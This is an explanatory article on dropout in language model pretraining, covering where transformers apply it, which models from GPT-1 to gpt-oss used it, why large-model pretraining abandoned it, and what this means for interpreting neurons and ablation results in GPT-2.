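# Dropout's disappearance from language model pretraining and what it means for neuron-level analysis

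## What are dropout, neurons and a privileged basis?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at every step. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to keep large networks from memorising small training sets, and it soon became standard. OpenAI used it to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Most large language models since then, including Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama, have not used it in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

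The change matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a network compute, because so much of that work studied GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest version, chooses the right one of two names to end a sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same model and task, partly to allow comparison with earlier findings. Researchers now apply the same methods, and often the same expectations, to models trained without dropout. Those expectations may not carry over if dropout is part of the reason GPT-2's neurons look the way they do, or that the model keeps working when someone removes a piece of it.

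### How dropout works

Suppose a layer produces a vector x. For each entry xᵢ the program draws a mask value mᵢ, which is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, and in place of xᵢ it passes on

mᵢ xᵢ / (1 − p).

The number p is the dropout rate. Each entry is kept with probability 1 − p, so dividing the kept entries by 1 − p leaves the average over many draws at xᵢ. For example, if the vector is (0.5, 2, −1, 3), the rate is 0.5 and the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0), the next layer receives (1, 0, −2, 0). The program draws a new mask on each pass. After training, dropout is turned off and the vector passes through unchanged.

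Dropout at rate p adds noise to each entry with a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times the entry's size, so the noise is as large as the entry at a rate of 0.5 and a third as large at 0.1.

Older papers can differ in notation and scaling. The *Dropout* documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used software library, defines p as above. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the standard reference on the method, instead use p for the probability of keeping a value. They also leave the kept values unscaled during training and shrink the weights afterwards, which is equivalent given suitable learning rates and starting weights.

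Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit helps only when several other specific units are present. A hidden unit is one of the values a network computes between input and output. Ordinary training adjusts each unit given what the others are doing at that moment, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. Such arrangements may fit the training data closely but fail on new data. With dropout, a correction that needs a particular partner fails whenever the mask removes that partner, so training favours units that are useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with conspiracies: ten plots of five people each will probably do better than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts.

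Dropout worked, at least on the problems of the time. The best comparable standard network made 160 errors on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels.

Fewer errors alone do not show that the units had become more meaningful. To examine the units themselves, Srivastava and colleagues trained two small networks to reconstruct MNIST digits. Each had a single layer of 256 hidden units, and the only difference was that one used dropout on that layer at a rate of 0.5. The two reconstructed test images about equally well. Without dropout, a typical unit on its own did not seem to detect anything recognisable. With dropout, units seemed to respond to edges, strokes and spots, and the average activation was about 0.7 instead of 2.0. Few matched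 comparisons like this exist for language models. This one is limited to one-layer networks trained on images of digits, with a high dropout rate, and the features were judged by eye.

*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2018) offers a counterpoint to the idea that dropout discourages co-adaptation. Its mathematical analysis finds that training with dropout produces negative weights on some simple data sets where the right output is just the sum of the inputs.

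### Coordinates and neurons in a transformer

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, and in a transformer "unit" can mean two different things. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which is a numerical code for the token, and every layer adds to it. At the end, a matrix converts the stream into scores for the possible next tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

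A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream x by a matrix W, applies an activation function f to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix V before adding the product back to the stream:

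a = f(Wx), and then x becomes x + Va.

The function f might be the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother variant. An MLP neuron is one entry of a, after f has been applied. A coordinate is one entry of x.

The hidden layer a is typically four times as long as the stream, so a model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates would have about 5,120 neurons in each layer. Each layer has its own neurons, but all layers share the same 1,280 coordinates. An active neuron adds a multiple of its own column of V to the stream, and that column can have a nonzero entry for every coordinate, so neurons are not paired with particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

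Dropout can act in either place. Applying it to a zeroes neurons. Residual dropout, which is applied to a block's output just before the addition, zeroes coordinates of that output but no neurons. So anyone who argues that dropout makes units meaningful has to specify which kind of unit they mean, and evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other.

### The rotation test

A vector in two dimensions is written as two numbers, and rotating the axes changes those numbers without changing the vector. Single coordinates are therefore worth studying only if something in the network treats the original axes differently from other directions, in which case those axes form a privileged basis.

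An architecture does not privilege the axes of its residual stream if we can rotate the stream and adjust the weights so that the network still computes the same function. If we apply an arbitrary rotation R to the stream, x becomes Rx. To compensate, we change every matrix W that reads from the stream, including the final matrix, to WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. We also change every matrix V that writes to the stream, including the embedding, to RV. Each matrix that reads from the stream now computes WRᵀRx, which equals Wx, its original output, so the network computes the same function in different coordinates.

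A rotation can change the coordinates of the stream without changing what a component computes from it. Suppose the stream is (5, 0) and a component reads it with weights (2, 1), giving 2·5 + 1·0 = 10. Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees turns the stream into (3, 4) and the weights into (0.4, 2.2), and the result is still 1.2 + 8.8 = 10. A researcher looking at the original stream would conclude that the first coordinate holds all the information, but after the rotation both coordinates are nonzero.

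Transformers also rescale the stream each time a block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change (the vector above has length 5 before and after), so with RMSNorm the symmetry is exact, as *ARO* (2026) explains. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. The dependence is slight, because the neighbouring matrices can absorb both steps.

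*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applies the rotation to a real model with 200 million parameters and RMSNorm. Randomly rotating every relevant matrix tended to make predictions worse, but the effect was tiny compared with the differences between training runs that start from different random weights, so rounding errors do not meaningfully break the symmetry.

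The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each entry separately. This makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features in a privileged basis often do not line up with the axes.

The test does not account for dropout, because it covers only the function that the finished network computes, when dropout is off. A model trained with dropout therefore passes as easily as one trained without it. During training, however, dropout sets particular coordinates to zero. Removing the first coordinate turns (5, 0) into (0, 0) but (3, 4) into (0, 4). Two networks that are equivalent after training can therefore perform differently during training, which may lead training to favor some orientations over others. As a result, a network can have privileged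 axes after training even if its architecture has none.

### Superposition, kurtosis and ablation

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A feature is some property of the input, such as the text being in French. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks, including one that represented five features in two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly along its neighbours' directions. This interference does little harm when features are sparse (most of them absent from any given input), because neighbours are seldom active together. Superposition can occur with or without a privileged basis. Among MLP neurons, it is one possible explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

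Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues (2023) used kurtosis to detect privileged axes. They computed it across the coordinates of the residual stream at a single token, then averaged over many tokens. If features point in random directions, each contributes roughly Gaussian values to the coordinates, and sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be about 3. If a vector of 1,280 coordinates had all its weight on one of them, the kurtosis would be close to 1,280. As a check, they applied a random rotation to real activations and got almost exactly 3.

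A kurtosis well above 3 indicates that the axes are special, but axes with a kurtosis of 3 may also be special if the features themselves have Gaussian values.

Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input. The choice can change the result. For example, if a neuron's value stays near 5 whatever the text, mean ablation will correctly show that it carries almost no information, but zero ablation may substantially worsen the model's performance only because later layers receive a value outside their usual range.

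### What dropout is supposed to explain

The first of two claims connecting dropout with neuron-level analysis is that dropout gives single units meaning. For hidden units, this claim rests on the co-adaptation argument, which holds that a unit that must be useful without particular other units should detect something useful by itself. But a useful unit may not be intelligible, because a neuron could help in many contexts and still respond to a mixture of unrelated features. For residual-stream coordinates, the claim depends on dropout creating a privileged basis. The LessWrong forum post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* argues from a toy model that this effect could matter in transformers, which sometimes use dropout where nothing else singles out the axes.

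The other claim is that dropout makes models redundant, and so robust to ablation. A network trained with missing values supposedly learns more than one way to do each job. *superposition and dropout*, a report on toy models posted to the Alignment Forum, describes this as the intuitive effect of dropout, and a commenter there expected the redundancy to appear across different MLP blocks of a transformer. GPT-2 small behaves as if it has this kind of redundancy. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and *Interpretability in the Wild* identified the attention heads that supply the name. When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads that do not normally supply the name did so instead. Such compensation is called self-repair, and it makes importance hard to measure by ablation, because a component with a good substitute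 will look unimportant.

It is unclear whether dropout produced those spare heads. Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network might withstand dropout by making many copies of each unit, and called this a "poor solution", for the same reason that repeating every symbol is a poor way to send a message over a noisy line. They expected units in the same layer to keep learning different things. Dropout also differs from ablation in that it zeroes scattered coordinates rather than removing a whole attention head, so a model trained to withstand one may not withstand the other. Whether dropout explains the spare heads therefore depends largely on where in the network it was applied.

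## Which language models were trained with dropout, and where was it applied?

Most transformers built between 2017 and 2019 used dropout at a rate of 0.1. Developers gave it up gradually. Google pretrained PaLM, presented in April 2022, without dropout, but Meta still used it to train OPT, released a month later. Neither OpenAI's GPT-2 paper nor the released code gives a dropout rate, so the usual figure of 0.1 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

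### Four places to put dropout

Dropout can act on the embeddings, the attention weights, the output of a block or the neurons inside an MLP block, and it removes something different in each case.

Embedding dropout acts on the residual stream before the first layer. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text, then applies dropout to the sum. A dropped coordinate starts at zero, but later blocks can still write to it.

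Attention dropout acts inside the attention heads. A head gives each token position j that it can see a weight wⱼ. The weights sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of vectors vⱼ computed from those positions. With dropout on the weights, the output becomes

Σⱼ mⱼ wⱼ vⱼ / (1 − p).

According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), dropout on attention weights prevents the model from relying too heavily on specific attention patterns. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one position and 0.1 on another. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the mask has a one in ten chance of removing the first weight, and the head then loses almost everything it would have passed on. This is the closest that dropout in a GPT-2-style model comes to ablating a head. Each head has its own mask, so a second head attending to the same position would usually still pass the information on. This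 is one way dropout might encourage spare heads like those in GPT-2 small, although it shows only that they would be useful in training.

Attention dropout cannot favor any coordinate over the others. It keeps or removes each vector vⱼ as a whole, so rotating all the vectors only rotates the result.

With residual dropout, and with ⊙ meaning entry-by-entry multiplication, an MLP block's update is

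x becomes x + m ⊙ (Va) / (1 − p).

The dropout mask affects only what a block adds to the residual stream, not what the stream already holds. GPT-2 small has two blocks in each of its 12 layers, so each coordinate receives up to 25 contributions, counting the embedding. If the dropout rate is 0.1 throughout, the probability that a coordinate receives all 25 is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. On a given pass, then, about 93% of coordinates are missing at least one contribution, though almost none are missing all of them.

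The last option is to mask the MLP neurons themselves:

x becomes x + V(m ⊙ a) / (1 − p).

This formula differs from the previous one only in whether the mask is applied before or after the matrix V, which determines whether dropout ever removes a neuron.

### GPT-2-style dropout never masks MLP neurons

GPT-2-style models apply dropout in the first three places but not the fourth. The effect on neurons can be seen in a block with two of them, whose values are 2 and 1. The first writes to the residual stream along (1, 0, 1) and the second along (0, 3, −1), so together they add (2, 3, 1).

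Residual dropout at a rate of 0.5 with the mask (1, 0, 1) changes this output to (4, 0, 2). Both neurons still contribute, the first adding (4, 0, 4) and the second (0, 0, −2). Applying dropout to the neurons instead, with the mask (1, 0), changes their values to 4 and 0, so the block adds (4, 0, 4) and the second neuron has no influence.

The co-adaptation argument depends on neurons disappearing in this way. Suppose one neuron wrongly adds 3 to a coordinate and another neuron in the same layer subtracts 3 to correct it. Residual dropout masks their total, which is zero, so the correction works under every mask. Dropout on the neurons at a rate of 0.1 would remove exactly one of the two on 18% of passes (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), leaving an error of about 3.3. Only dropout on the neurons discourages neurons in the same layer from relying on each other like this.

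Residual dropout does discourage some dependence between layers. If the correcting neuron is in a later block, its contribution passes through a separate mask, and at a rate of 0.1 the correction again fails 18% of the time. The same reasoning applies to attention heads, because residual dropout masks the combined output of all the heads in a block and doesn't remove one head while keeping the others.

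Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) encountered this distinction in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which studied five replications each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights. They were trying to explain why many neurons seemed to be near duplicates, including 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Dropout was a plausible explanation, because a network that keeps losing neurons might benefit from having copies.

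Gurnee and colleagues listed dropout as one of five possible explanations for the similar neurons, but pointed out that in these models it acts on the MLP layer's output and not on the neurons. That kind of mask removes the same coordinates from both copies' outputs, so a copy in the same layer offers little protection. They also found very few literal duplicates when they compared the neurons' weights, and took this as support for two of the other explanations. The similar neurons might differ on rarer features, or might compute the same feature with independent errors that average out.

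The two places are easy to confuse. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, Thomas (2026) describes training a model the size of GPT-2 small and lists "feed-forward neuron activations" (feed-forward layers are also called MLP blocks) among the results that 10% dropout discards. This is accurate for T5, an older Google model, but not for the GPT-2 layout.

### The record, model by model

The table covers pretraining only. "Stated" means the developers, or researchers working with the model at the same company, gave the dropout setting in writing. "Inferred" means the setting comes from code, a configuration file or an earlier model. "Not mentioned" means the model's paper doesn't mention dropout.

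| Model | Year | Dropout rate | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 2017 | 0.1 (base model); 0.3 or 0.1 (big model) | Embeddings and block outputs; attention weights in at least one experiment | Stated |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention weights, block outputs | Stated |
| BERT | 2018 | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention weights, block outputs | Rate stated; places inferred from code |
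| GPT-2 | 2019 | Probably 0.1 | Probably as in GPT-1 | Not mentioned; inferred from GPT-1 |
| T5 | 2019 | 0.1 | Attention weights, block outputs, MLP neurons, and both ends of the stack of layers | Stated |
| T5 v1.1 | 2020 | 0 | Nowhere | Stated |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 0 | Nowhere | Stated for a 7-billion-parameter model with the same set-up |
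| PaLM | 2022 | 0 | Nowhere | Stated |
| OPT | 2022 | 0.1 | Throughout, except the embeddings | Stated |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Probably 0 | Probably nowhere | Inferred from released configuration |
| Pythia | 2023 | 0 | Nowhere | Inferred from released training configuration |
| Llama | 2023 | Probably 0 | Probably nowhere | Not mentioned |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | 0 | Nowhere | Inferred from released training configuration |
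| Qwen3 | 2025 | Probably 0 | Probably nowhere | Inferred from released configuration and code |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Probably 0 | Probably nowhere | Inferred from released configuration and code |

### From translation to GPT-1 and BERT

The original transformer was a translation system, and its dropout rate depended on the model and the data. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the big model used a rate of 0.3 for English to German, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and 0.1 for English to French, with 36 million. The base model used 0.1, even on the smaller data set. Later accounts tend to simplify this. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, for example, gives typical rates of 0.1 for large data sets and 0.3 for smaller ones.

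Sources also differ on where dropout was applied. "Attention Is All You Need" describes dropout on the embeddings and on the output of each sub-layer in its account of the training method. It mentions dropout on attention weights only briefly, in a separate constituency parsing experiment where both attention and residual dropout were tuned. Many later descriptions list all three places as standard.

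The 2017 paper also includes a small matched comparison, in which some dropout clearly helped English to German translation with the amount of data used. Without dropout, the base model's score fell from 25.8 to 24.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, rose from 4.92 to 5.77. A dropout rate of 0.2 gave results close to those at 0.1.

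OpenAI carried the method over to general language modelling with GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report "residual, embedding, and attention dropouts with a rate of 0.1" in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained the model for 100 passes over more than 7,000 unpublished books. The version of GPT-1 in Hugging Face's widely used library of language models follows the same layout, with one dropout step in the attention block for the weights and another for the output.

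Google trained BERT later in 2018 to fill in missing words, and its developers reported the same dropout probability, 0.1, on all layers. However, Google's code applies dropout to the embeddings, the attention weights and the block outputs, but not to the MLP's hidden activations, which are its neurons.

### How good is the evidence for GPT-2?

GPT-2 deserves more scrutiny than the other models because so many interpretability findings come from it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) never mentions dropout. It describes the model as largely following GPT-1 "with a few modifications". These were moving the normalisation step to the start of each block, adding another normalisation step after the last block, changing the starting weights, and enlarging the vocabulary, context length and batch size. The natural reading is therefore that GPT-2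 kept GPT-1's dropout rate of 0.1 in the same three places.

The released code doesn't show whether the model was trained with dropout. It contains no dropout, but it only runs the finished model, which doesn't require dropout, and includes no training code. The released hyperparameters, the settings chosen by the developers, don't include a dropout rate, only the vocabulary size, the context length, the length of the residual stream, the number of heads and the number of layers.

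Many people take the figure of 0.1 from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Its GPT-2 configuration has separate dropout settings for block outputs, embeddings and attention weights, each with a default of 0.1. A fourth setting, also 0.1 by default, applies to an optional summary layer that isn't used to predict text. These defaults apply when someone trains a GPT-2 model with this library without changing them. They are not a record of what OpenAI did in 2019, and may themselves be inferred from GPT-1.

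People who tried to reproduce GPT-2 at the time did not know either. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a replication of the largest version in 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy lists ways the copy might differ from the original and singles out dropout and the learning rate schedule as uncertain, because OpenAI had not released its training code. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, assumes that GPT-2 used dropout because it inherited the method from the original transformer.

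The GPT-2 paper gives some reason to doubt that the model kept GPT-1's dropout settings. All four sizes of GPT-2 still underfit the training data, meaning that they had not yet learned all they could from it. Dropout is mainly a remedy for overfitting, so OpenAI would have had a reason to lower the rate or remove it. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each size, and they may have adjusted other settings without reporting it. Still, they described GPT-2 as following GPT-1 apart from certain changes, so a reader would expect any setting they didn't mention to be the same. This inference is strongest for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and stream length as GPT-1.

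However, I would not base an argument on the exact dropout rate. If an argument depends on how dropout was used, the replications that Gurnee and colleagues studied are a better choice than OpenAI's own models, because researchers outside OpenAI can check how the replications were trained.

### T5 masked its neurons

T5, which Google released in 2019, is the exception among the early models. Its developers applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 to the attention weights, the block outputs, and the hidden layer inside each MLP block. They also masked the residual stream as it entered the stack of layers and again as it left. Unlike residual dropout, the mask at the exit acts on everything the stream has accumulated, so a masked coordinate is zero when the model makes its prediction.

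The co-adaptation argument therefore applies much more directly to T5's neurons than to GPT-2's. Dropout removes about a tenth of a T5 neuron's neighbours on each training pass. This rate is far below the 0.5 used in Srivastava and colleagues' digit networks, so the effect could be much weaker.

A year later Google released T5 v1.1, which it pretrained without dropout. Comparing it with the original T5 doesn't isolate dropout's effect on neurons, because Google also replaced the ReLU activation function with a gated one, in which the model multiplies two hidden vectors together, and changed the mixture of training data. Either change could alter what the neurons represent.

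### A gradual change

Some developers had already stopped using dropout by the time T5 appeared. ALBERT was a 2019 version of BERT that shared weights between layers to save memory. *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* recounts that ALBERT's developers removed all dropout and saw a significant improvement in performance. Google researchers published both ALBERT and T5 in the same year, though T5 used dropout in more places than earlier models.

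GPT-3 followed in 2020, and its paper does not mention dropout. OpenAI described the architecture as the same as GPT-2's, apart from a change to the attention pattern. GPT-3's dropout rate is best treated as unknown. A figure of 0.1 would depend on the earlier inference plus a second one, and a shared architecture doesn't imply shared training settings.

Large language models from the spring of 2022 differed in their use of dropout. Google reported that it pretrained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without dropout. Meta's OPT, intended as an openly available counterpart to GPT-3, used a rate of 0.1 "throughout" except on the embeddings, which leaves some doubt about whether the MLP neurons were included. Raschka's remark that most models after GPT-2 abandoned dropout is fair as a summary, but OPT is an exception.

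The evidence for the third model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, is unusually explicit, but it comes from a later paper about a smaller model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and training set-up as Chinchilla, and reports that DeepMind trained it "entirely without dropout, stochastic depth, or layer dropout". Stochastic depth and layer dropout skip whole layers or blocks at random during training. Their absence matters for ablation research, because a model trained with them would be expected to keep working when a researcher removes a layer.

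BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research collaboration, came out that summer. Its released configuration sets dropout to zero for both the attention weights and the block outputs. These values need not match the ones used in training, because the file is used to load the finished model, and dropout has no effect at that stage.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed the Pythia models for studying how language models develop during training, and published the settings it used. *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs*, a blog post, notes that the released configuration sets both attention and hidden dropout to 0 for pretraining. "Hidden dropout" here means dropout on vectors the size of the residual stream, not on the MLP's hidden layer, which has no dropout setting of its own.

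For Llama, the same post notes only that Meta's 2023 paper does not report using dropout. That alone is no better than the evidence for GPT-2, since neither paper mentions dropout and both companies released code without it for running the model. People still conclude that GPT-2 was trained with dropout and Llama was not, and the context justifies this. GPT-2's paper refers to an earlier model that used dropout. Llama's paper lists weight decay and gradient clipping among its training settings, where dropout would normally appear too, and compares its training approach to that of GPT-3 and PaLM.

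More recent open models fit the same pattern. The Allen Institute for AI's training configuration for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 sets embedding, attention and residual dropout to zero. The released configurations of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss have only one dropout setting, for attention weights, and it is zero. The dropout settings of closed models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are not public.

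A model pretrained without dropout may still have been trained with it later. Google used a rate of 0.1 for most of PaLM's fine-tuning, the shorter training on particular tasks that follows pretraining, and advised users of T5 v1.1 to turn dropout back on for fine-tuning. Chat models always go through further training after pretraining, so the pretraining record covers only part of their history.

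## Why did large-model pretraining stop using dropout?

The usual explanation is that large language models are trained on most of their text only once. Dropout protects against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that is rarely trained on the same passage twice has little opportunity to memorise, so dropout has little benefit, and its noise still slows learning. Matched comparisons broadly support this explanation, and they also show that dropout becomes useful again when text is so scarce that developers have to repeat it many times.

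### The single-epoch argument

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. During the first epoch, every batch is a fresh sample of text, so a step that lowers the model's loss on the batch tends to lower it on new text too. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower its loss by memorising passages it has already seen, which doesn't help it predict new text.

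Dropout makes memorising harder, but it also changes what training optimises. Training with dropout minimises the average loss over texts and random dropout masks, whereas people use the finished network with no masks. The weights that minimise this average are not, in general, the ones that work best without masks. Accepting this may be worthwhile if the model would otherwise overfit, but if it wouldn't, dropout has no benefit to justify the mismatch.

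*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) argued for collecting more text, training on it for a single epoch, and removing dropout and every other regulariser (a method for discouraging overfitting). Repeating data was normal at the time. Google had trained BERT for 40 epochs, and Komatsuzaki estimated that GPT-2 was trained for either 20 or 100.

To test this, Komatsuzaki trained a transformer with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps. Some runs made ten passes over 45 million tokens and others made one pass over 450 million, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.1. The single-epoch run without dropout needed only about 20,000 steps to match the best loss that the ten-epoch runs reached in 65,000. Dropout raised the loss, and higher rates raised it further. With dropout, repeating the text made little difference, as one would expect if dropout both hinders memorising and slows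 learning.

Whether dropout helps depends on model size as well as the number of epochs, because a small model may be unable to memorise its data even after several passes. Over ten epochs, Komatsuzaki's 18-million-parameter model did best with no dropout, while a 128-million-parameter model did best with a dropout rate of 0.1. The case of GPT-2 therefore remains open, because training for 20 or more epochs would have made dropout a natural choice, but the model still underfit its training text.

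The single-epoch argument shows that omitting dropout was reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of why any particular company did so. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) offers it only as a hypothesis about the largest models. Raschka's version, which Thomas quotes, is also a guess, supported by small replications of GPT-2 in which dropout did not help. Researchers also disagree about which models omitted dropout. Xue and colleagues list GPT-3 among them, while *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) lists it among those that kept it.

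### Tests on text seen once

Liu, Bauer and Manning ran the first systematic test six years after Komatsuzaki's paper, in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They pretrained BERT on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the text collection used to train the original Pythia models. Within each comparison, they changed only the dropout in the attention and MLP blocks.

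Liu and colleagues compared BERT models trained with no dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. They trained Pythia models with no dropout, with a rate of 0.3, and with "early dropout", which they applied for the first 35% of training and then switched off. They also trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at a rate of 0.15, averaging the loss at each rate over three random seeds.

Models pretrained without dropout did better on every measure of ability:

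- **Loss:** both BERT and Pythia predicted held-out text better.
- **BLiMP:** Pythia more often gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differed in one point of grammar.
- **SQuAD:** after fine-tuning, BERT answered questions about a passage more accurately.
- **MNLI:** after fine-tuning, BERT was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

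Early dropout also did worse than no dropout. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model the harm grew with the rate: the gap was smaller at 0.15 than at 0.3, but even at 0.15 the model learned more slowly and less stably. This graded effect makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one badly chosen setting. (Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could edit facts stored in the BERT models, which concerns the models' internals more than their ability.)

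The study has several weaknesses. One is that the Pythia comparisons leave out 0.1, the rate that GPT-2 probably used.

The batches were also very small, at 32 sequences for the 160-million-parameter model and 4 for the larger one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences for GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which to change the weights, and Min's experiments suggest that this noise is itself a regulariser. Models trained with so much noise may have benefited less from dropout than models trained with ordinary batch sizes.

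The length of the Pythia runs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues give 1.5 million steps in one place, but elsewhere report turning early dropout off at step 77,821 of roughly 220,000. Even 1.5 million steps, with 4 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens each, would have trained the larger model on only about 12 billion tokens, or nine per parameter. That is less than half of the 20 that Elhoushi and colleagues treat as the best use of a fixed computing budget. A short run favours whichever model learns faster, so it can't show whether the model with dropout would have caught up.

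The main text describes the masked model as BERT-base, but an appendix describes it as BERT-Large. This matters less, as long as both models in each pair were the same size.

Evidence on a dropout rate of 0.1 comes from smaller experiments. Thomas trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on 3.3 billion tokens, and removing dropout reduced the test loss from 3.692 to 3.641, lowering perplexity by about 5%. The run also finished about 15 minutes (roughly 7%) sooner because the program no longer had to generate and apply dropout masks. Thomas ran each version only once, but the reduction in loss was more than three times that from gradient clipping, a common way of stabilising training.

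The evidence on early dropout, which is applied only at the start of training, is less consistent. The idea came from work on image classifiers, where it made gradients from different batches more similar and so helped models that underfit. *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) tested it on language models with about 50 million parameters. Lowering the rate gradually from 0.1 to 0 over the first 5,000 steps gave a perplexity of 2.26, compared with 2.29 for no dropout. Stopping dropout abruptly at step 5,000 gave 2.33.

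Liu and colleagues stopped dropout abruptly, which may partly explain why their early dropout failed. But Hillier and colleagues describe the benefit of stopping it gradually as weak. They also found that dropout made gradients agree less throughout training, the opposite of the proposed explanation.

### Fine-tuning and scarce text

Fine-tuning usually means several passes over a small data set, so the single-epoch argument doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on when they fine-tuned their BERT models, whether or not they had used it in pretraining. They used a rate of 0.1 for two epochs of SQuAD and 0.15 for three epochs of MNLI. They were following standard practice and did not test whether dropout helped during fine-tuning.

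Pretraining can run into the same problem when there is not enough text, for example in a less common language. Two groups compared dropout on plentiful and on scarce text, and in both cases its effect reversed:

| Study | Training text | Measure | No dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Plentiful, not repeated | Accuracy on masked tokens (higher is better) | 64.5% | 63.6% |
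| Xue and colleagues | 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | Accuracy on masked tokens (higher is better) | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Hillier and colleagues | OpenWebText, a large web collection | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Hillier and colleagues | Simple English Wikipedia, repeated | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.26 | 1.88 |

Xue and colleagues used the T5 v1.1 design. Repeating training text lowered their model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Dropout recovered 1.2 of those points, so it only partly substituted for new text, but no other regulariser they tried made a clear difference. Dropout worked about as well when they switched it on after the first 6% of training, which let the model learn faster at the start. Larger models needed higher dropout rates. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy still fell late in training with a dropout rate of 0.1, and rates of 0.2 or 0.3 worked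 best.

Dropout's effect also depends on where it acts. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Dropout on attention weights at a rate of 0.1 stopped the loss on held-out text from rising, but barely improved scores on other tasks. The same rate inside the MLP blocks raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. Gao and colleagues apply this MLP dropout after the activation function, so it removes MLP neurons, which GPT-2-style dropout never does. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high.

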